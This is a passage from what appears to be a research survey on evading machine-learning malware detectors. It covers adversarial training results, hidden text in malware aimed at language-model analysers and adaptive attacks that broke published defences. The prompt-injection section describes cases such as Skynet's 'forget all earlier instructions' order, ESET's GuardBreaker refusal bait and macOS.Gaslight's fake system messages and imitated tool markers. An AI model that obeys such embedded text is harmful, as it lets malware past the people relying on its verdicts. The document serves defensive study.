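Chen and colleagues describe an increase of about half a percentage point in the false positive rate as acceptable. Whether a company would agree depends on how many harmless files it scans, since these usually far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a company receives 100,000 harmless PDFs and 100 malicious ones a day, and each model catches all the malicious ones.

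| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (ordinary network) | 70 | 59% |
| 0.56% (certified, one-branch changes) | 560 | 15% |
| 1.89% (certified, also insertion anywhere) | 1,890 | 5% |

Most files blocked by the ordinary network are malware, but 19 of every 20 blocked by the last network are harmless, so staff may start releasing blocked files without checking them. The organisation has to deal with these false alarms every day, while the extra robustness helps only when someone sends malware altered to evade the detector.

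A company could raise the model's threshold to bring the false positives back down. Some malicious files would then lose their certificates, because the lowest score in their range would no longer reach the threshold. A useful comparison therefore needs models set to the same false-positive rate, and the certified figures don't provide one.

The rates are also uncertain. The test set had 2,698 harmless PDFs, so 0.07% corresponds to two files, 0.56% to 15 and 1.89% to 51. A few unusual documents could have changed the 0.07% figure a lot. A company would need a much larger test on its own mail before it could rely on any of these rates.

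### When adversarial training helps Android detectors

Bostani and colleagues investigated why adversarial training works in some malware studies and fails in others. They varied the data, features, model type and the attack used in training together. They used two collections of Android apps and compared linear models, decision trees and neural networks.

One set of features came from DREBIN, which records a very large number of properties, few of which occur in any one app. The other came from RAMDA, which uses far fewer features, and each app has more of them. Two methods of altering feature lists produced the training examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD) tends to produce examples that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence, while JSMA tends to produce examples that the model classifies as harmless by a narrower margin.

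To test the results, the researchers altered real malicious apps with two attacks that produce working apps. PK-Greedy, by Pierazzi and colleagues, transplants code from harmless apps, using full knowledge of the detector. EvadeDroid doesn't need to know the detector's parameters. Each test started with 1,000 malicious apps that the detector had caught.

The type of model made a large difference. Training with PGD and up to 100 changed features lowered the linear DREBIN model's F1 score on ordinary apps from 86.1 to 72.6. A neural network trained with PGD and up to 50 changes scored 89.7, slightly above its original 88.9. A linear model has one weight for each feature, so if it learns to ignore a sign of harmlessness in altered malware, it also ignores that sign in harmless apps. A neural network can learn to ignore the sign in apps that also have certain suspicious features and still use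 it in other apps.

The choice of features also affected robustness. Bostani and colleagues used JSMA to train 20 neural networks on each feature set, each with a different limit on the number of changes. Against PK-Greedy, 17 of the RAMDA networks scored above 50% on the researchers' measure of robustness, compared with 12 of the DREBIN networks. RAMDA has fewer features, which gives an attacker fewer changes to choose from and lets the training attack cover more of them. But RAMDA's ordinary F1 scores were lower even before this training, at 82.8 for the neural network compared with 88.9 for DREBIN's, so a designer who switches to RAMDA loses some detection performance.

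Training on stronger attacks did not reliably make models more robust. On one collection of apps, training with JSMA gave better protection than training with PGD in 120 of 240 comparisons. JSMA often worked better for neural networks and PGD for linear models. Allowing very many changes gave little or no benefit and sometimes made the model less robust. Increasing the share of altered malware in training often helped neural networks. It also made linear models more robust but greatly reduced their ordinary accuracy.

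Training on real altered apps gave the most surprising result. The table shows how many altered apps a DREBIN neural network still caught when training and testing both allowed up to 50 changed features.

| Attack used in training | Caught after PK-Greedy | Caught after EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, on feature lists | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| JSMA, on feature lists | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| PK-Greedy, on real apps | 63.6% | 0.3% |

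Training on PK-Greedy gave the best protection against PK-Greedy and almost none against EvadeDroid. Training on EvadeDroid did worse still. With a limit of 80 changes, the resulting network caught 17.7% of EvadeDroid's apps, while one trained with JSMA caught 50.9%. This supports Tong and colleagues' finding that models tuned to one real attack generalise poorly. However, training on real altered apps usually reduced the accuracy of linear models and decision trees on ordinary data much less.

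Bostani and colleagues explain these results by comparing the features that change during training with those that a real attack changes. Training helps most when these two sets overlap. They found that this overlap mattered more than the smoothness of the boundary between malicious and harmless apps.

### Mistakes that make a defence look better

Bostani and colleagues also criticise how researchers evaluate adversarial training. One mistake is to report how many altered files the trained model catches without saying how many the original model caught. They recommend a relative measure:

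$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times 100$$

R_h is the percentage of altered files that the hardened model catches, and R_v is the percentage that the ordinary model catches. If the hardened model catches 80% and the ordinary one already caught 70%, training has reduced the share of missed files by only a third, from 30% to 20%. Reporting only the 80% would credit adversarial training with robustness that the model already had.

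An attack with perfect knowledge of the detector can still search badly or consider too few kinds of change, so it is also a mistake to treat it as the worst case. A network trained on PK-Greedy, a perfect-knowledge attack, caught 63.6% of the apps PK-Greedy altered. EvadeDroid uses less information about the detector but got nearly everything past the same network, a weakness that a researcher who tested only PK-Greedy would have missed.

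Researchers may also claim to have tested realistic attacks without checking all the conditions that a working file must meet. The results can then make a detector look weaker than it is if the test allows impossible changes, or stronger if it restricts the attacks unnecessarily.

Their own tests are also limited, because the attacker could make only as many changes in testing as in training. Using the same maximum makes it easier to compare defences, but a criminal has no reason to stay within it.

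### Training on raw Windows programs

The PDF and Android detectors all used hand-designed features. Some Windows detectors read a program's bytes directly, which makes adversarial training much slower because the attack has to rewrite the program without breaking it. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) made adversarial training practical for MalConv, a neural network that reads up to two megabytes of a file.

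The experiment used three attacks. The first moves pieces of code elsewhere in the program and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. The second rewrites instructions in place without changing what they do, and the third appends bytes to the end of the file. Each training batch contained four original programs and four altered ones.

In earlier work, attacks that rewrite instructions took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. At that speed, the attacks alone would have taken about 31 years for one pass through the training data, which needed 55,000 batches. Lucas and colleagues limited the two attacks that change code to ten iterations, made them up to 16 times faster and ran more than 140 attacks at once on 13 servers. A pass then took between one and ten days.

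The training worked well against the kinds of attack it had used. In the best cases, the attacks' success rate fell from 90% to 5% for moving code, from 26% to 6% for rewriting instructions, and from 84% to 30% for appending bytes. The attacker knew the whole model and had up to 200 iterations, far more than the limit used in training for moving code or rewriting instructions. However, each test used only 100 malicious programs, all of which the attack software could process. This excluded packed programs, for example, which are common among malware.

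Choosing the changes with the model's gradient was essential. When the researchers trained the model on randomly moved code, attacks that moved code still succeeded 78% of the time. Training on moves chosen to fool the model reduced this to 13%, and each altered program took at most 20% longer to make. Using one iteration of the attack instead of ten still reduced the success rate to 30%, in less than a third of the time.

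Training on examples made by moving code reduced ordinary detection only slightly, from 96% of malware to about 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Training on examples made by appending bytes reduced it to 17% when the attack could make files up to 5% longer, and the resulting model was also easier to evade than the original. Limiting the added bytes to 1% of the file during training gave better results and some protection against longer additions.

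A detector trained on all three attacks came close to the best result for each. Lucas and colleagues also tried changing the most influential bytes without keeping the program working. This took much less computation and gave some protection against every attack. A follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, calls this method promising but far less effective.

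### Combining several models

A company can also use computing time for extra checks after training. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-level detector built without adversarial training and measures how its accuracy, speed and robustness affect one another. The detector first compares a file with signatures of known malware and a list of known harmless programs. A model based on decision trees then examines the file without running it, and finally a second model reads a report of what the program does in an emulator.

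Producing that report takes about 8 seconds, while extracting features for the second level takes about a quarter of a second. The standard version sends the emulator every file that the first two levels don't settle, including most harmless programs. It needed at least 4 seconds per file on average, so a scanner that handled one file at a time could check at most 21,600 files a day.

Ponte and colleagues made the detector about ten times faster by letting the second level approve files as well as block them. In one of the fastest versions, a file passes immediately if the second level estimates a malware probability of 3.7% or less. This version still detected about 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, ten times the rate Lucas and colleagues used.

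The researchers then altered 700 malicious programs, mostly by adding content from harmless ones, and tested 37 versions of the detector. The slow standard version was the most robust in almost every test. The fast version was weaker partly because an attacker who fooled the second level avoided the third. The fast version's third level had also learned from only 3,373 reports, compared with 67,611 in the standard version, and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Under attack, a compromise version that sent more files to the emulator had a detection rate less than 10 percentage points below that of the standard version.

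Much of the standard version's robustness came from its signatures, which stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker didn't know them but only about 25% when the attacker did. Ponte and colleagues expect their robustness figures to be optimistic, because they did not attack the third level directly or use the full detector's outputs to adjust the files.

Even failed attacks slowed the detectors down. The altered files were larger, and more of them reached the emulator. An attacker might therefore be able to overload the detector by sending many such files, which Ponte and colleagues plan to study.

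## Instructions hidden in malware for the language models that read it (2025–2026)

The malware detectors described so far learned from labelled files and return a score or a verdict. Some security teams now also use large language models, the text-generating neural networks behind chatbots. A program extracts readable text, such as source code or error messages, from a suspicious file and sends it to the model with a question. The model returns a verdict or an explanation of what the file does, sometimes within seconds.

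Malware authors have begun to add text to their files for language models to read. The text has no effect when the malware runs. They may use it to claim that the file is harmless, order the model to report nothing, or try to make the model stop its analysis. This form of evasion requires neither a gradient nor a substitute model.

It is unclear how many organisations are exposed. IT Brew cites a 2026 report by the email security company Mimecast, in which 55% of surveyed organisations used AI for threat detection and monitoring, up from 46% a year earlier. That figure covers every kind of AI, so the share using language models is probably smaller.

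### One input for the question and the file

A language model receives its instructions and data as a single sequence of text, called the prompt. In malware analysis, the prompt contains the analyst's question followed by the file's contents. Suppose the analyst asks whether a script is malicious, and the script contains a comment saying that a security team has already approved it. The model should treat the comment as part of the script, but it may treat the comment as information from the analyst.

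An attack that exploits this confusion is called *prompt injection*. It is *indirect* if the attacker places the text in data that the model reads, such as a file or a web page. ESET, a Slovak security company, attributes the weakness to the design of today's language models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content.

Unlike the game text that fooled Cylance's scanner, text written for a language model can influence the model by what it means, so an attacker can guess what to write without studying the model first.

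A successful injection might let an attacker change a verdict and also attack the analyst's computer. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes setups in which a language model operates a disassembler, a tool that turns a program's machine code into readable instructions. Some also let the model run commands on the analyst's computer, which an attacker could use if they controlled the model's actions. Check Point raises this as a concern but reports no case of it.

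### What the hidden texts try to do

Check Point's report described a Windows program named Skynet, which an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program contained a clumsily written order for a language model to forget all earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that there was no malware. Skynet looked like an experiment. It collected private files from the computer but only printed them to the screen, and it set up network resources that it never used.

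Skynet was the first publicly documented case, according to SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), but it may not have been the first such malware. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, identifies Fruitshell as the first. Fruitshell is a script that lets an attacker control a computer remotely, and a two-line comment at the top claims that it only generates prime numbers. Cisco's research group Talos confirmed text aimed at language models in four malware families, including Fruitshell, and collected 84 samples from these families between January 2025 and July 2026.

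Other attackers copied the Fruitshell comment. In the 15 months after someone first submitted the script to VirusTotal, Talos found the same words in nine other scripts from at least four actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one evasion text, possibly this one, to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. Copying a comment takes little skill, so such tricks can spread more easily than attacks that need a custom search program.

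Some malware authors repeatedly claim that their code is harmless. In March 2026, Cloudflare found a script on a service that runs customers' code. The script contained thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, in several languages. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) says the notices described the code as legitimate and routine. The company found the script while investigating a surge in customers using the service to relay internet traffic, which Cloudflare treats as abuse.

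Other hidden texts are meant to provoke a refusal. In September 2026, ESET described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script, which downloads a program that installs further malware, contains a comment requesting help with building a nuclear weapon. Developers train language models to decline such requests, so the attackers presumably hoped that a model reading the script would stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

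Malicious software packages have used similar tricks. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) includes an analysis of a package whose opening text was apparently meant to disrupt tools that pass the start of a file to a language model. SentinelLABS mentions that the leaked Shai-Hulud code also contained a special string intended to stop Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, from analysing it.

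macOS.Gaslight, a program that steals data from Apple computers, has a more elaborate text. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to North Korea. It contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks, memory failures and other problems, which could lead an AI agent to conclude that its own session had broken down and abandon the analysis. The text also imitates the markers that an analysis tool might place around a file's contents. A model could therefore mistake the messages for output from the tool itself.

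Attackers can also bury malicious code in filler. ESET cites a JavaScript package that repeated one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times. Researchers thought the author wanted to fill the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, so that the model would not read the malicious code after the filler.

Phishing emails use filler differently. Researchers at Sublime Security found emails in which attackers had hidden a sportswear newsletter or a whole romance novel in a font too small for people to see. The hidden text contains no instructions for the model, and the attackers apparently hoped that enough harmless material would outweigh the evidence of harm, as with the strings added to fool Cylance's scanner.

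### Attempts and successes

Most of these discoveries show what an attacker wanted to happen, which is weaker evidence than a scanner that gave the wrong answer.

| Case | Intended result | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet | A report of no malware | Failed against two models in Check Point's test |
| GuardBreaker | Refusal to analyse the file | ESET reports no test |
| macOS.Gaslight | Abandoned or refused analysis | SentinelLABS reports no test |
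| Phishing emails with filler | A harmless verdict | Sublime's researchers did not see it work |
| Malware collected by Talos | Various | The best techniques worked in about 35% of test runs |
| Notices to AI reviewers | A harmless verdict | Mixed results in Cloudflare's test |

Check Point gave Skynet's code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued with the analysis. Both models were April 2025 versions and the hidden text was crude, so the result is weak evidence about newer models or better-written text. The positive results from Talos and Cloudflare come from the companies' own tests, not from real attacks in which a customer's scanner let malware through because of hidden text.

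Accounts of these cases sometimes present what the text was built to do as something it did. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) says that the malware manipulates triage tools, "causing them to misinterpret or abort analysis". SentinelLABS had examined the file without running it and described only what the text was built to do. No static antivirus engine on VirusTotal detected the file on 23 June 2026, but that doesn't show that the fake messages worked, because they target language models rather than static antivirus engines.

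There is some informal evidence that forbidden topics can trigger a refusal. The blog danq.me (2026) shows a conversation in which the safeguards of the chatbot Claude blocked a request to summarise an article about the trick. A malware scanner may use a different model or different safeguards, so this shows only that the idea behind GuardBreaker is plausible.

Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell security products. They have the best access to new malware, but they also benefit when customers worry about it. ESET's article, for example, ends by recommending managed detection and response, a service it sells. But Check Point reported an attack that failed, and Cloudflare reported that the notices often backfired. The evidence may also understate the threat, because a file that evades every scanner is less likely to reach a researcher who would write about it.

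### Cloudflare's test of hidden comments

Cloudflare ran the most detailed of these tests, using 100 scripts that its blocking rules had confirmed as malicious or abusive, including 52 for phishing and 35 for relaying traffic. It inserted between 1 and 1,000 misleading comments at random points in each script, then asked seven language models whether the script was malicious. Cloudflare did not name the models but classed three as frontier models and four as cheaper, faster ones.

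There were 23 versions of each script and 18,400 calls in total. Seven models, 100 scripts and 23 versions would account for only 16,100 calls, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference. The table shows the share of scripts each model flagged. The averages are simple means of the seven rates.

| Model | No added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
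| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Average | 68% | 67% | 75% |

Cloudflare describes a U-shaped relationship between the number of comments added and detection. A few reassuring comments resemble ordinary documentation and may lead a model to judge the code harmless. Detection rises again with a thousand comments, because the model is more likely to treat them as an attempt at deception.

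Only the first cheaper model clearly fits this description. Its detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments and recovered slightly to 72% with 1,000. The third cheaper model's rate fell by five percentage points and hardly recovered. For the other five, 20 comments either made no difference or improved detection, and 1,000 comments improved it further. On average, adding 20 comments gained the attacker almost nothing, and adding 1,000 made detection more likely.

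Even the 90% detection rate may be misleading. The first cheaper model could process at most 376 KB of a script, and 33 of the 100 scripts were larger than 3 MB. To flag 90 scripts, it must have flagged at least 23 of those 33 after processing no more than about an eighth of each. It may have had a low threshold for calling a script malicious. Cloudflare included no harmless scripts, so its test didn't measure any model's false-positive rate.

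The language of the comments also affected some models' detection rates. With 1,000 comments, switching from English to Russian raised the third cheaper model's rate from 68% to 82%. Most other differences between languages were only a few scripts out of 100.

### File size and the 53% figure

Cloudflare also grouped the results by the share of each file taken up by comments. Detection averaged 67.3% without added comments and 53.3% when comments were less than 1% of the file. It rose to 77.0% when they were 1–10%, and to about 98% or 99% above 25%. Cloudflare concluded that misleading comments work best when they are a tiny part of the file.

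File size could also explain this. Twenty comments totalling 10 KB make up a tenth of a 100 KB file but only 0.3% of a 3 MB file. The group with less than 1% comments therefore probably contains many large files, which the models often missed anyway.

| File size | Scripts | Detected without added comments | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
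| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Without any added comments, the models detected only about 51% of the 64 scripts larger than 100 KB, so a group made up mostly of these scripts would have a detection rate close to 53% even if the comments had no effect. Among files of similar size, adding 20 comments slightly raised detection in some size groups and slightly lowered it in others, and these changes almost cancel out when weighted by the number of scripts. The 53% figure is therefore weak evidence that a few comments can deceive a model.

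The evidence about large files is stronger. Detection rates were between 12% and 18% for files over 3 MB, whether the researchers had added no comments or as many as 20. The largest context window in the test held 2.8 MB, so no model could read any of these files in full. Many were mostly legitimate software libraries, and the few malicious lines may have been in a part the model never received. Cloudflare also found that models missed malicious code that fit in the window when thousands of lines of harmless code surrounded it.

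Large scripts may have been harder to classify for other reasons too, since Cloudflare didn't test the same malicious code with different amounts of library code. But attackers can easily make a file larger without writing anything persuasive. Bundling libraries is normal practice, so the extra code looks less suspicious than a thousand notices addressed to an AI reviewer.

Talos's results are more favourable to attackers who rely on words. Its best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, though Fetterman calls the method's overall impact inconsistent. A one-in-three chance is still worth having if adding the text takes no effort, unless another part of the defence uses the text to catch the file.

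### Treating the file's text as evidence

Fetterman recommends keeping language models in the analysis process but building the tools so that they always treat text in a sample as evidence, not as instructions. A tool can put markers around the file's contents and tell the model that everything between them is untrusted. The analysis in Schneier's post suggests that tools are most at risk when they pass the start of a file to the model without clearly separating it in this way.

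macOS.Gaslight shows how an attacker might get around fixed markers. If the file contains a convincing copy of the closing marker, the text after it appears to be outside the file. The tool could choose new random markers for each file, which an attacker couldn't copy in advance. That would not solve the whole problem, since a model may still follow an instruction that it has correctly recognised as part of the file. SentinelLABS therefore advises developers to be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model entirely.

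Cloudflare suggests deleting a script's comments and giving its variables neutral names before the model sees it, because a reassuring name can also mislead the model. It calls deleting comments "highly effective" but reports no test of it. In Cloudflare's own experiment, the researchers added only comments, so deleting them would only have restored the models' original average detection rate of about 67%.

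Deletion also works less well on compiled programs, which contain no source comments. Skynet's instruction was an ordinary string in the program's code. A tool that removed every string would also remove web addresses, file names and other evidence that an analyst needs.

For long files, Cloudflare recommends sending the model the developer's own code first and leaving out standard libraries where possible. It also recommends asking specific questions, such as whether a script is a phishing page, rather than general questions about abuse. Both are sensible responses to its results on large files, but it published no figures for either. An attacker could try to get past the first measure by hiding malicious code in a modified copy of a well-known library, so the tool would need to check that each library matches the official version before skipping it.

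### Refusals and garbled answers

A refusal helps the attacker only if the system then lets the file through. ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks. In Cloudflare's test, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals when scripts contained 1,000 comments or more. An automated system that blocks files only when the model answers "malicious" would let the script through in those cases, even though the model had not classified it as harmless.

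Cloudflare excluded these malformed answers when it calculated detection rates by the share of a file made up of comments. The 98.9% rate for files that were mostly comments therefore covers only usable answers. A system that let the script run whenever the answer was unusable would have a lower detection rate.

Treating refusals as alarms can cause false alarms, because harmless files can also mention weapons or other forbidden subjects. If the system blocked every file that caused a refusal, an attacker could get a legitimate program blocked by adding a forbidden request to one of its comments. Having a person review such files avoids that problem but creates work, and ESET warns that attackers could deliberately cause delays by steering AI agents towards steps that need human review. Running a conventional scanner first would reduce the number of files that people have to check.

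### Using the hidden text as a clue

Text can mislead a language model only if the model can read it, so other software can search for that text too. In September 2026, Talos released CAIRN, a free research tool that does this. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that the tool examines data about a file, such as its extracted strings and antivirus labels, without downloading or running the file. CAIRN has up to 24 filters, one of which looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. Others look for signs that the malware itself uses a language model.

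Searching for known phrases is most effective when attackers copy one another. A search for the exact Fruitshell comment would find all nine later scripts that reused it. But an attacker can rephrase or translate the instructions, and the search may miss the new version, although Fetterman argues that hidden instructions are always detectable because they have to be in plain text.

The filter will also match some harmless files, such as test files written by security researchers, and may match code in which developers have left honest notes for AI programming assistants. Cloudflare raises a similar concern about legitimate AI applications with overzealous documentation, and recommends checking the comments' claims against what the code does. A comment claiming that a script only generates prime numbers is much more suspicious if the script opens a network connection and contains no code for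 finding primes.

A tool that deletes comments should therefore search them first, because they may contain a warning sign that helped some of the models in Cloudflare's test recognise malicious scripts.

### Combining the model with other checks

Hidden instructions have no effect on software that doesn't interpret language. Schneier's post lists several checks that still work, including signature rules, code parsing and rules based on a program's behaviour. If a script downloads malware in a sandbox, the sandbox will record the download regardless of the script's comments. These checks have their own weaknesses, but an attacker would have to defeat them separately.

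ESET recommends against letting any single language model declare code safe, and suggests comparing several models. If an instruction misled each of two models 35% of the time, and their errors were independent, it would mislead both about 12% of the time. Real models probably make some of the same mistakes, especially on long files, so the benefit would be smaller. Blocking a file whenever either model flags it would also add false positives.

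The order of the checks also matters. If a language model can approve files early, an attacker who fools it avoids the later checks, as in the fast version of Ponte and colleagues' detector. If the model can only mark a file as more suspicious or send it for more analysis, a misleading comment may remove one chance of detection, but the file still has to pass every other check.

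## Published defences that failed when attackers adapted

ESET and Cloudflare recommended several defences against hidden text without publishing tests of them. Designers of defences against adversarial examples usually publish tests, but the results depend on which attacks they tried. In 2018 and 2020, two groups of researchers retested 22 published defences, 21 for image classifiers and one for speech recognition, and showed that 20 protected less than the original papers had claimed.

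In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that every new defence should face an adaptive attack, built after the designers have settled every detail. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker may adapt again. Older attacks are a weaker test because most of them rely on the gradient, so a defence can stop many at once by making the gradient unusable.

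### How rounding can hide an attack

In 2013, an attack search by Biggio and colleagues stalled in flat regions of a neural network's score, and a defence can create such regions too.

The toy detector from the first section computes 3a + 2b − c and blocks files that score 2 or more. Suppose its designer rounds c to the nearest multiple of 5 before computing the score. The attacker has a malicious file with a = b = 1 and c = 0, and can change only c.

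| c | c after rounding | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Blocked |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | Blocked |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | Blocked |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | Allowed |

Three units of c are enough to get the file past the detector, whereas the attacker would have needed four without the rounding. But the rounding also keeps the score constant near c = 0, so the gradient for c is zero and a gradient search stops where it started. A designer who tested the detector this way would wrongly conclude that the file can't get through.

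The attacker can restart the search by ignoring the rounding only when computing the gradient. A rounded number is close to the original, so the line "output = c" is a reasonable smooth approximation of the steps. This approximation gives the score a slope of −1, so increasing c should lower the score. The attacker adds one unit at a time, runs the real detector after each, and evades it after the third.

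Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. If a defence passes the input x through a processing step g before the classifier f, and g(x) is close to x, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The right-hand side needs only the gradient of the original classifier at the processed input. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The attacker must still use the real g to compute the classifier's output. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for that computation too, their attacks became far weaker or failed.

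The term *obfuscated gradients* describes defences whose design deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. Rounding can cause this. Randomness can too, because it changes the gradient every time the model runs, but the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Very long computations can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, and the attacker can then use a stand-in for the computation or rewrite the problem in different variables.

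### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the original papers' limits on image changes.

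One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value in an image with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so its designers wrote an attack for it and used that attack in adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

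Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with ramps when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network with ordinary adversarial training and no encoding kept 47%. The encoding had made the network less robust, because the network had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a stronger one.

Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack that accounts for many of these random choices at once as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging gradients, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

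Only two defences kept the accuracy their designers had claimed when Athalye and colleagues attacked them. Both used adversarial training, one in its standard form and the other in a variation.

### Thirteen more in 2020

Designers responded by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no defences were published with an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To find out whether the defences had also improved, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They picked the thirteen to cover a range of ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for published defences in general. But they made the selection before attacking and reported every case.

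The table shows two defences from each retest. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to about 0.031.

| Defence | Retest | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | Under 5% |

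PixelDefend uses a model of what ordinary images look like to clean up each picture before classifying it. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which values survive, so the output changes abruptly. Its designers intended this because it makes the gradient useless to attackers. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smoothed out these changes and revealed the overall slope.

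The error-correcting defence trains several networks on different yes-or-no questions and combines their answers. Much of its apparent strength came from rounding errors that spoiled the gradient, because its code applied a series of functions that nearly cancelled out. Once Tramèr and colleagues left these functions out of the attack, accuracy dropped below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong answers in turn, from five starting points each, and accuracy fell below 5%.

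These attacks used only well-known techniques. The original tests had often failed because designers reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They claim only that the tests gave no good reason to trust the defences, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

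Later work has mostly confirmed these findings. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the 2020 guidelines greatly reduced the number of weak defences that attract attention, and that adversarial training is one of the few methods that kept any advantage. A retest of language model safeguards in October 2025 produced the same finding as the 2018 and 2020 retests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but adds that it is hard to scale to larger models, doesn't protect against other kinds of attack and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The experiments on malware detectors showed similar limits.

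### Signs of a weak test

Readers of a paper can't usually build their own attack on its defence, but they can check whether the reported results make sense. Athalye and colleagues list several patterns that suggest a failed search:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones, which should do at least as well.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has all the same information and more. The original paper on thermometer encoding contained this sign. Adversarial images built on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.
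- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses.
- A larger budget for changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- Unlimited changes don't bring the success rate to 100%.

An attack that is working properly should also improve with more computing time. When Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack on the k-Winners-Take-All defence for 400 steps instead of 40, it made no steady progress and seemed to find adversarial images by chance.

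The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy against changes of up to 0.5. Changes that large can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right about more than one class in ten. The paper's attack must therefore have missed many adversarial images. The designers took the same results as evidence that their defence did not depend on spoiled gradients, because accuracy fell quickly as the allowed change grew.

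A test can be too weak without showing any of these signs. One paper described a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores change. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial images, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear sign in the paper that the test was too weak. Standard attacks tend to produce images that either barely cross the boundary between classes, so that noise pushes them back, or receive unusually confident scores. Tramèr and colleagues instead made images whose scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of them.

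### Recent malware and intrusion-detection defences

An attacker can slightly alter any pixel of an image. Files and network traffic allow fewer kinds of change but often much larger ones, so the accuracy figures for image defences don't carry over to security tools. The same testing mistakes can still occur when researchers evaluate those tools.

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) proposes a defence for Windows malware detectors that runs the model ten times with random parts switched off. If the results differ, it rounds the file's features more coarsely and uses a second model. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) describes a group of decision-tree models trained to recognise altered attacks in network traffic.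 *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes a defence that adds small random changes to traffic data when someone appears to be probing the detector, so that the prober gets unreliable results.

| Paper | Attacks it reports | Any designed against the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and Doppalpudi | FGSM, three forms of PGD and C&W, which use gradients; Square and HopSkipJump, which use queries; attacks that keep the file format valid; a stand-in for the rounding, with averaging over the randomness | Yes, the last |
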